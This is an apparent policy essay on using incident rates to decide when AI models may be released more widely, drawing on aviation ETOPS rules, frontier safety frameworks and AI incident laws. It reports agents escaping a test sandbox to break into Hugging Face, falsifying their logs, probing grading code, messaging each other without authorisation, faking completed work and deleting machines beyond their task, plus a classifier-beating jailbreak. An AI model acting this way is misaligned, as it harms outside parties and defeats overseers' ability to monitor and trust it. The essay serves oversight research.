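The general public got access for a different reason. Anthropic says it developed Fable, with safeguards that block or limit the model in risky areas, to release Mythos-level capabilities more widely. Safeguards also helped restore access after US export controls forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls followed the discovery of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic added a classifier (software that recognises a particular kind of content) that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

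A classifier's high success rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If a classifier missed 1% of attempts at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Developers can find out whether anyone gets through only by monitoring the model in service. Anthropic can do this because it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for safety problems.

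### What the companies' safety frameworks require

The large developers set out their conditions for release in *frontier safety frameworks*, company policies for managing the most severe risks of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy should work. The company chooses a measure of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the risk measure passes a set level, the safeguard measure must reach a set level too. If it can't, the company should stop development or deployment until it can.

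OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

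OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical and released it with safeguards suited to High.

These thresholds work in the opposite direction from those in ETOPS, where good performance qualifies an engine for wider use. A model that performs well at a dangerous task needs more protection before its developer may release it. Under such a framework, a developer can therefore release a model that is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack but often deletes its users' files.

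Most evidence from service comes after release. OpenAI keeps monitoring for forbidden content and adjusts its safeguards in response. When someone reports a new jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and adds the attack to its future tests. This resembles the duty under ETOPS to find and fix the cause of each shutdown, but OpenAI's process has no equivalent of the ETOPS shutdown limit, which lets everyone see when the fixes have fallen short.

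Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so each company could have raised its score by at least 20 percentage points by adopting methods that others already used.

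Several of the weaknesses they found would also prevent a framework from working as an evidence-based gate. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as a pause, and it was unclear who could insist on one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to establish when the framework commits the developer to very little.

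The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the model framework on which the criteria are based, so a company with a different but sound approach might have scored badly. The assessment dates from December 2025, before OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release.

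### The first stage is inside the company

A new model's first users are usually its developer's employees. They may use it for weeks or months before any customer does, often with fewer restrictions. An agent that works on the developer's software may have access to the company's source code, passwords and thousands of powerful processors. Internal use is therefore already a stage of deployment, and incidents can happen during it.

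In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer was using the agents. A few weeks later, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level partly by the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

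OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. The hold was an internal gate, although OpenAI did not say how much evidence it would need before starting the run.

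OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it had focused on the activities it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, so an incident rate from that period could have missed incidents in the other runs. The new system examines all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

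One of OpenAI's new rules comes close to withdrawing permission automatically. If the monitors find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A gate needs this kind of default for cases where the evidence is unclear.

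A developer could also keep a model at this first stage and never release it. The developer would then know every user and could watch every session and shut down every copy. Criminals could not try thousands of jailbreaks on the model because they would have no access to it. This would greatly reduce the risk from a model whose main danger is misuse by strangers.

But keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the danger is what the model might do by itself, the developer's network is one of the worst places for it to go wrong. Employees may also use the model to help build its successor, so a fault could spread to the next model before anyone noticed. Outsiders learn about internal incidents mainly when the company chooses to tell them.

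Internal use also does not produce the kind of record needed for a wider release. OpenAI warns that its results from internal use do not directly measure safety outside the company, because employees and customers use the model differently. An engineer who runs an agent for hours on a research project may expose faults that a customer asking for a recipe never would, but will probably not try to trick the agent into helping with a crime. A developer would still need a limited external release, like the GPT-5.6 preview, before it could judge the model on its service record with the public.

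### Which parts of a gate exist

Between them, the developers already have some form of most of the seven parts of a scheme.

| Part | What developers have in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A ladder of stages | Internal use, trusted partners and general release | A fixed order that applies to every model |
| An event to count | OpenAI's severity levels and its categories of forbidden content | A definition shared by all companies |
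| A measure of exposure | Logged requests, replies and agent sessions | A required amount of use before each stage |
| A threshold | Capability levels such as High and Critical | A maximum incident rate in service |
| A rule for changed systems | New tests for a new model, and forecasts based on its predecessor's conversations | A rule for how much of the old record counts |
| A rule for withdrawal | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal activity | A similar published trigger for models on general release |
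| Someone with authority to decide | Company leaders, with informal pressure from the government | An independent person or body with the power to refuse |

A developer could add the missing threshold for common failures using data it already collects. Suppose OpenAI required a new model to take level 3 actions in fewer than one in 10,000 agent sessions before release. To be 95% confident that the model met this threshold, it would need 30,000 sessions with no such action, or about 47,000 if one occurred. If its employees ran 3,000 sessions a day, this could take 10 to 16 days, about as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted.

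A developer might prefer to require only that the new model do no worse than the old one. Sol would have failed that test, and OpenAI would have had to keep it internal until its rate of level 3 actions fell. OpenAI could object that defenders would have waited longer for a model that is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. A regulator would have to weigh that kind of delay when choosing the threshold, before knowing which model would be delayed.

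## What would count as an AI incident

A limit on the incident rate needs a definition of an incident clear enough that two people who read the same record arrive at the same count. This has proved difficult even for jet engines. The FAA began tracking in-flight shutdowns for ETOPS in 1985, but airlines still disagreed with the agency about what counted as a shutdown when it wrote a definition into federal regulation in 2007.

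### Disputes over engine shutdowns

A compressor stall, a disturbance in the airflow through a jet engine, can leave the engine unresponsive to the throttle. The pilot can sometimes fix this by cycling the start control, which briefly shuts the engine down and restarts it. Some people argued that this should not count as a shutdown, because the engine then ran normally for the rest of the flight. The FAA decided that it does count, however brief the interruption, because the pilot did shut the engine down.

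Many modern engines have a control system that detects when the flame has gone out and relights it without crew action. Continental Airlines complained that the FAA's draft definition did not cover this feature. The FAA agreed to exclude automatic relights, reasoning that the control system was only doing what the agency had certified it to do.

An engine that keeps running without producing usable thrust does not count either. The FAA left these events out because the crew had not physically shut the engine down and because the agency had never counted such events before. Some argued that they should count, since the aircraft has in effect lost that engine for the rest of the flight.

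The regulation, quoted in PilotsCafe's *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)*, lists the inability to get the desired thrust among the causes of a shutdown. Under the last exclusion, however, a loss of thrust counts if the crew responds by shutting the engine down but not if they leave it running. The same fault can therefore raise the shutdown rate on one flight and not on another.

Whether an event counts does not depend on how dangerous it is. A two-second interruption counts, but hours without useful thrust do not. The advantage is that investigators can usually establish afterwards whether someone shut an engine down, whereas they could argue at length about how much thrust is usable. The FAA loses less information by excluding these cases because manufacturers must still report losses of thrust separately from the rate.

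People disagreed even about whether "in-flight" covered an engine that failed while the aircraft was accelerating down the runway. So the FAA changed the wording to "airborne", which it explained as the wheels not touching the ground.

Because one engine shutdown greatly raises a small fleet's rate, airlines feared that regulators would revoke their approval over events they could not control. According to the FAA, many comments on its proposal sought to reduce the number of events that counted or to soften the consequences of a high rate. An AI developer whose next release depended on an incident count would have the same motive, and could dispute more events, because it is less clear whether an action was "harmful" or "unauthorised" than whether an engine stopped.

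### What the present laws count

Several laws already define AI incidents, but the definitions are designed for reporting serious harm to authorities, not for calculating an incident rate.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the broadest binding definition. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
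- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are broadly the most capable ones.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm caused by a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving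 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit deception.

A *catastrophic risk* under SB 53 is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

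New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois share this definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The final version of New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

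An earlier version of the New York law seems to have defined incidents more broadly. According to National Law Review, developers would have had to disclose events including critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a frontier model. Either could happen without hurting anyone. New York apparently gave up this evidence about near misses when it adopted California's definition.

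The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also runs a monitor that classifies news stories, but it cannot require companies to report anything.

The "hazard" category covers more than near misses. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models could create serious cybersecurity risks. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classified this story as a hazard because the harm was plausible but had not occurred. A count that treats a company's warning and a narrowly prevented attack as equal would be of little use in deciding whether a system should move to the next stage of deployment.

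| Definition | Least harm that counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same | Provider, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
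| SB 53 | Bodily injury, or no harm for some deception | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Only the deception category |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the new New York office | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Only the deception category |
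| OECD | Any harm of the kinds it lists | Nobody; its monitor uses news stories | None | Yes, as hazards |

### Three ordinary events

Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and the user spends a week in hospital. This is serious harm to health, so it would be a serious incident under the EU AI Act if the Act covers the chatbot or the model behind it. It would not be a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. One patient is far below the threshold of 50, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though the law does not define that term.

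If an agent tries to delete a hospital's patient records and the permission system blocks it, the OECD would presumably call the attempt a hazard. The EU definition doesn't cover it because no harm followed, and SB 53 covers it only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A developer could therefore block many such attempts without having to report any of them.

In the last of these cases, a customer uses a model to write messages that trick a company into sending him $2 million. This is an incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm from the use of an AI system. It is probably also one under the EU Act, which includes indirect harm to property, though the provider could object that the system did not malfunction. It is not an incident under SB 53 because the loss is far below $1 billion. Even a much larger fraud might not qualify, since a person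 directed it.

The blocked deletion is the most informative of the three events for a deployment gate. It shows how the agent behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm, and a developer can detect it automatically. But it is also the least likely of the three to be covered by the binding definitions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company used only internally. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

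KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. The public therefore learned of the attack from the victim, not through an incident-reporting law.

At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this was likely. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, was arguable. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived their developer or simply used every available means to solve the task, and even less clear that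 the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the category also requires.

Later evidence weakened one of these doubts. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deception, but it does not show whether catastrophic risk increased. Arnold and Llerena point out that a regulator may need a report to answer such questions, but under SB 53, whether a report is required depends on the answers.

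The position in Europe is also uncertain. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases publicly. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption would be harder to claim for it because it was already on general release in July. Even if the Act applies, someone would have to show that the damage at Hugging Face was serious enough.

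| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 definition | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose puts a user in hospital | Yes, if the Act covers the provider | No | Incident |
| Safeguard blocks the deletion of patient records | No | Only with the deception the law describes | Hazard |
| Customer commits a $2 million fraud | Probably | No | Incident |
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Uncertain | No, according to the state official | Probably an incident |

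A company can still be sued over an event it did not have to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, blaming the break-in on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But a lawsuit comes months after the event and concerns one company's conduct, so it cannot supply the running count of incidents that a gate needs.

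### Was the system in service?

On an ordinary reading, the break-in did not happen in service, because OpenAI was running an evaluation and had switched off safeguards that it applies to its products. An engine failure on a test stand does not count toward the engine's ETOPS rate, and by the same logic the break-in would not count toward an AI model's incident rate.

A failure on a test stand stays there, whereas the agents damaged a company that had no part in the test. A scheme that ignored this difference would leave the most serious known event of its kind out of the record and give developers a reason to label risky internal work as testing.

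Counting everything that happens in a test as an incident would be just as bad. Testers try to make models misbehave, so a developer that tested thoroughly would have a worse record than one that barely tested. SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception avoids penalising developers for running them.

A better rule would count any action by an agent that reaches a person or system outside the test environment, whatever the company calls the activity. It would exclude anything the agent does inside that environment, including successful attacks on targets that the testers provided. Investigators could usually tell from network logs whether an action reached outside it, without deciding what the agent intended.

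Bonta has similarly said that developers must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing and development as well as in service (Duball, 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for serious events such as breaking into computer systems. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors. That is a reason to examine the details, but the proposal would close a gap in the law.

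The regulator would also have to decide which model's record the break-in belongs to. Most of the blame falls on a research model that has no public record. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, but they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so it would be unfair to count this event in the released product's incident rate. The event is still evidence of what the model will do if those safeguards fail, so the regulator should see it at the gate, listed separately from the rate.

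### What a precursor would need

None of the legal definitions would work for counting incidents at a gate. Incidents that kill 50 people are too rare for a regulator to tell a careful developer from a reckless one by counting them, so the regulator would need to count a precursor that happens often enough to measure.

Besides being frequent, the event has to contribute to serious harm, so that reducing it makes the harm less likely. An agent's spelling mistakes are frequent, but eliminating them would not make a break-in any less likely. The event also has to be hard to reclassify, because people will try to keep it out of the count once permission depends on the count.

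There is some evidence from the months before the break-in that suitable events exist. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had increasingly tried to probe the systems around its tasks, including by searching for hidden files and for the code that graded its work. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Both behaviours were milder forms of what the agents later did to Hugging Face.

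In May, agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website, according to Mission Local. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report by researchers who later found about 17,000 posts by agents on the site, a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. SB 53 did not require it to, since nobody was hurt.

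Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Counting such events against a written threshold might have helped, because someone with a duty to act would have seen the count rise.

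This is only one case, and OpenAI used its knowledge of the break-in to improve the monitors it used to search the old training data. If the same behaviour had increased in another model without leading to harm, the company would have had less reason to search that model's data. To show that a precursor predicts serious harm, researchers would need to record it in many models in advance and see which ones later caused harm.

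### Comparing the candidates

**Unauthorised actions** are the incidents most closely connected to the break-in, which consisted of a long series of them. "Unauthorised" is hard to define, because a developer could reduce the count by giving its agents wider permissions. To prevent this, the scheme could fix a written list, for each type of task, of the accounts, files, systems and sums of money that the agent may use, and count any attempt to go beyond it.

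The list would have to describe the task as well as the account. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted three virtual machines that its user had not named, it may well have used an account with permission to delete any of them. If so, a rule based on the account's permissions would have missed the deletions, but a list of the three machines it was allowed to delete would have caught them.

Attempted harmful actions should count even when a safeguard blocks them, because the agent has already failed and only the safeguard is left. This is closer to flying a two-engine aircraft on one engine, which ETOPS counts, than to an automatic relight, which the FAA excludes. In an automatic relight, a built-in system restarts the engine, so the aircraft still has two working engines.

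**False reports of completed work** are also common in at least some settings. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena describe a model that was supposed to update a web application but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. The refund agent would do something similar if it told a customer it had sent the money when it had not.

False reports lead less directly to serious harm. Most only waste someone's time. But people supervise agents partly by reading their reports, and agents that falsify their logs can make every other count unreliable. An auditor could compare a random sample of reports with what happened. The scheme should count any materially false report, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. This avoids disputes over intent, which make SB 53's fourth category hard to apply.

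**Actions reversed by a human** are the easiest to record, since software can log every cancelled payment or restored file, but they are the weakest candidate. People reverse actions when they change their minds, and they don't reverse bad ones they never notice. If the retailer went from checking every refund to checking one in fifty, reversals by its employees would fall by about 98% even if the agent had not improved. The measure would look best just after supervision was reduced, when the regulator most needed to know about problems.

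OpenAI's response to the break-in suggests another candidate, which is **bypassing an outsider's security controls**. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. Duball reports that it did so where a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. A bypass is fairly concrete, requires no injury, and can happen during a test. The affected organisation can also confirm it independently.

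| Candidate | Frequent enough? | Connection to serious harm | How someone could lower the count unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted actions outside a written task list | Probably, for busy agents | Strong for accidents and loss of control | Write a very generous list |
| False reports of completed work | Probably | Indirect, mainly through weaker supervision | Audit only easy tasks |
| Actions reversed by a human | Yes | Weak | Check less often |
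| Bypassing an outsider's security controls | Perhaps, across a whole developer | Very strong | Decide that a control was not really a security control |

For agents, attempted actions outside the task list look like the best events to count first. A regulator could use the other events to check that count. For example, if the count fell while false reports rose, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the agents were hiding what they did.

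Reporting rules can be looser than this. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change what governments know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or security failures. They expect the list to change, because an event becomes less informative once people understand it. A changing list makes sense for learning, but it would make an incident rate unreliable, since a model could appear to improve merely because its familiar failures were no longer on the list. ETOPS avoids this problem by combining a fixed definition for the rate with a wider duty to report, and an AI scheme would need both.

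### One event or several?

Critics could still doubt that any single event can serve for AI as an engine shutdown does for aircraft. An engine has one main job, and losing both engines is a specific, easily described disaster. A general-purpose model can fail in ways that have little in common, such as deleting a company's files, giving dangerous medical advice or helping someone make a weapon. An agent that never exceeds its permissions may still give terrible advice, and a model that helps a criminal may be following its instructions perfectly.

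The objection is right about a single count, but ETOPS never relied on one. The shutdown rate covers engine failure, and the FAA handled other dangers separately. It estimated that cargo and baggage fires occur about once in 10 million flight-hours and that cabins lose pressure roughly once in every 1 to 10 million. The FAA used these figures to support rules about fire suppression and reserve fuel, and did not try to combine them with the shutdown rate into one measure of safety.

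An AI regulator could keep a separate count for each hazard. For agents, it could count attempted actions outside the task list. For a chatbot that people ask about their health, it could have doctors review a sample of conversations and count the answers that would be dangerous to follow. Each count could determine the deployment stage only for the uses it is relevant to, so a poor record on medical advice would not stop the same model from processing refunds.

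The more separate counts a regulator uses, the more likely a model that is good enough is to fail one by chance. If there are ten counts, and such a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The regulator could require more use before the gate or set slightly looser limits, but the first delays deployment and the second makes it easier for an inadequate model to pass. It is therefore better to use a few counts for the hazards that matter at a particular stage than a long list that applies at every stage.

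Some hazards may have no usable precursor. Help with a biological weapon is the clearest example. The people who want it will try to look like ordinary researchers, and the developer may never find out that the model's answer was useful to them. Counting blocked requests would not solve this, because the count depends on how many people ask and how strict the filter is, and it excludes the requests that got through. For such hazards, a regulator would have to rely on tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack, even if every count in the service record looked excellent.

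There will also be hazards that nobody thought to count. Before 2026, few people would have proposed a limit on messages between agents that were supposed to be working alone. A wider duty to report unusual events could help the regulator notice such behaviour and add it to the list. The new count would start only then, unless the developer had logs detailed enough to reconstruct the earlier numbers.

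## Turning AI incident reports into rates

Once a regulator has defined an incident, it needs a count of incidents, a measure of exposure and an estimate of how many incidents nobody noticed to calculate a rate. Public databases of AI incidents supply only a count, which depends heavily on what the press covers.

### Why public databases cannot open a gate

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection that relies mainly on news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that 148 more were added between May and July 2026. The OECD's monitor of news stories recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. By September, the OECD had listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

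Reported AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but this increase does not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how often AI use causes harm, how much people use AI, and how likely they are to report the harm. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, reported incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

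Driverless cars provide a check on the press-based count, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had no driverless-car incidents in 54% of the months and at most four in any month, while the companies reported collisions every month, with a maximum of 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together. Allowing for news stories up to six months late did not produce a significant correlation. Some mismatch was likely anyway, because the database also includes cars outside California and Teslas under human supervision.

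Press attention can distort the count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that more incidents reach the AI Incident Database when public interest in AI is higher. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A developer could therefore have few recorded incidents because its system is safe, because few people use it, or because few reporters write about it.

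The databases also combine very different systems and events. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents, and roughly a quarter of them involved deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. Even cases on one subject can be hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general news stories.

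A regulator can still use these databases to discover kinds of harm it had not thought to count. But to decide whether a particular agent should move to the next stage, it needs data from the companies that run the agent.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

A regulator could measure an AI agent's exposure in many units, and they can give opposite answers about which of two agents is safer.

Suppose two developers each offer an agent that writes software. In one month, each agent has 50,000 users and causes 20 incidents. Agent A does a million short tasks, while agent B does 200,000 long ones. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

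| Unit of exposure | Agent A | Agent B | How a developer could inflate exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 10,000 users | 4 | 4 | Include people who hardly use the agent |
| Per 100,000 conversations | 5 | 20 | Start a new conversation for each request |
| Per billion tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | 1 | 0.1 | Make the model reason at greater length |
| Per 100,000 completed tasks | 2 | 10 | Divide one job into several tasks |
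| Per 100,000 agent-hours | 20 | 5 | Count time the agent spends waiting |
| Per million actions with real effects | 10 | 20 | Divide one change into several small ones |

Agent B has a tenth as many incidents per token as Agent A, but five times as many per task. Both rates are correct. A customer who wants a job done may care most about incidents per task, while someone planning how many agents to run at once may care more about incidents per hour.

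The best unit of exposure for a gate is usually the one closest to the event that the regulator counts. If the regulator counts attempts to go beyond a written task list, a good unit is an action with real effects, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, but not reading a page. Each such action is an opportunity for the agent to do something it should not. The regulator should also count attempted actions that a safeguard blocked as exposure, because otherwise a blocked deletion would add an incident without adding any exposure.

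False reports of completed work are better counted per task, since an agent normally reports once per task. For this rate, the regulator should count every task the agent starts. If it counted only completed tasks, the developer could leave out those that ended in disaster, along with their incidents.

ETOPS shows why the unit and the limit have to stay together. Boeing asked the FAA to replace engine-hours with engine flight-hours, arguing that the name "in-flight shutdown" implied counting only hours in flight. That sounds more logical, since an engine cannot have an in-flight shutdown on the ground, but the FAA refused.

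The change would have raised every engine's shutdown rate. Suppose engines spend 10% of their running time on the ground. A fleet with 5 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has a rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours, which just meets the limit for 180-minute routes. If only its 225,000 flight-hours counted, the same 5 shutdowns would give a rate of 0.022, and the fleet would exceed the limit. The FAA would have had to change the limit as well.

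An AI developer that switched from counting tasks to counting tokens could change its apparent record far more. A scheme should therefore fix the unit before service begins and, if the unit later changes, set a new limit and recalculate the old record.

### Incidents that nobody notices

An AI error can go unseen for months, whereas a flight crew is very unlikely to miss an engine stopping in flight. A retailer that relied on complaints to find the refund agent's errors would hear about some wrongful refusals but almost none of the fraud, because a customer whose false claim is paid has no reason to complain.

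Checking a random sample gives a better estimate. Suppose an agent completes 2 million tasks, and reviewers examine a random 100,000 of them and find 4 incidents. Earlier tests showed that these reviewers catch 80% of the incidents in the tasks they examine.

- **The rate:** 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, so the sample probably contained about 5 incidents, or 5 per 100,000 tasks.
- **The total:** the agent did 20 times as many tasks as the reviewers examined, so the estimate for all 2 million is 100 incidents.
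- **The upper bound:** when reviewers find 4 incidents, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the number they would find on average is about 9.15. Since 9.15 ÷ 0.8 × 20 ≈ 229, the true total could plausibly be more than twice the estimate.

If the developer divided the 4 known incidents by 2 million tasks, it would report 0.2 incidents per 100,000 tasks, one twenty-fifth of the estimated rate. About 96 of the estimated 100 incidents would also remain undiscovered, so nobody would have repaired the damage or looked for the cause.

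Worse monitoring makes an uncorrected record look better. In the next table, the agent has the same estimated rate in every row, and only the monitoring differs. All rates are per 100,000 tasks.

| Monitoring | Incidents found | Uncorrected rate | Corrected estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every task and catch 80% | 80 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Reviewers check 5% of tasks and catch 80% | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 11.4 |
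| Reviewers check 5% of tasks and catch 40% | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 15.7 |

If the regulator limited the uncorrected rate to 1 per 100,000, only the developer that checked every task would fail. That developer would be the only one to pass if the regulator instead required the upper bound to be below 10 per 100,000. The second rule rewards developers for checking more tasks, because more evidence narrows the gap between the estimate and the upper bound.

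The correction works only if someone knows how many incidents the reviewers miss. The regulator can measure this with *seeded errors*, known incidents that an auditor secretly adds to the tasks under review. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%. But with only 50 seeded errors, the true rate could be as low as about 68%, which would raise the upper bound on the agent's total from 229 to about 270. If reviewers caught 400 of 500, their true catch rate would probably be at least 77%, and the bound would be about 238.

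Seeded errors can also mislead if they are easier to spot than real ones. An auditor might copy kinds of fraud already known to the reviewers, who would then do well on the test but miss new kinds. To reduce this problem, the auditor could take errors from real incidents at other companies, or give a smaller sample to specialists with more time. The auditor, not the developer, should choose which tasks to examine, because the developer could pick the easy ones.

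False alarms can also inflate the rate when incidents are rare. If reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless task in 10,000, they would report about 10 false incidents in the sample of 100,000, more than the 4 real ones. A second person should confirm each incident before it counts toward the rate.

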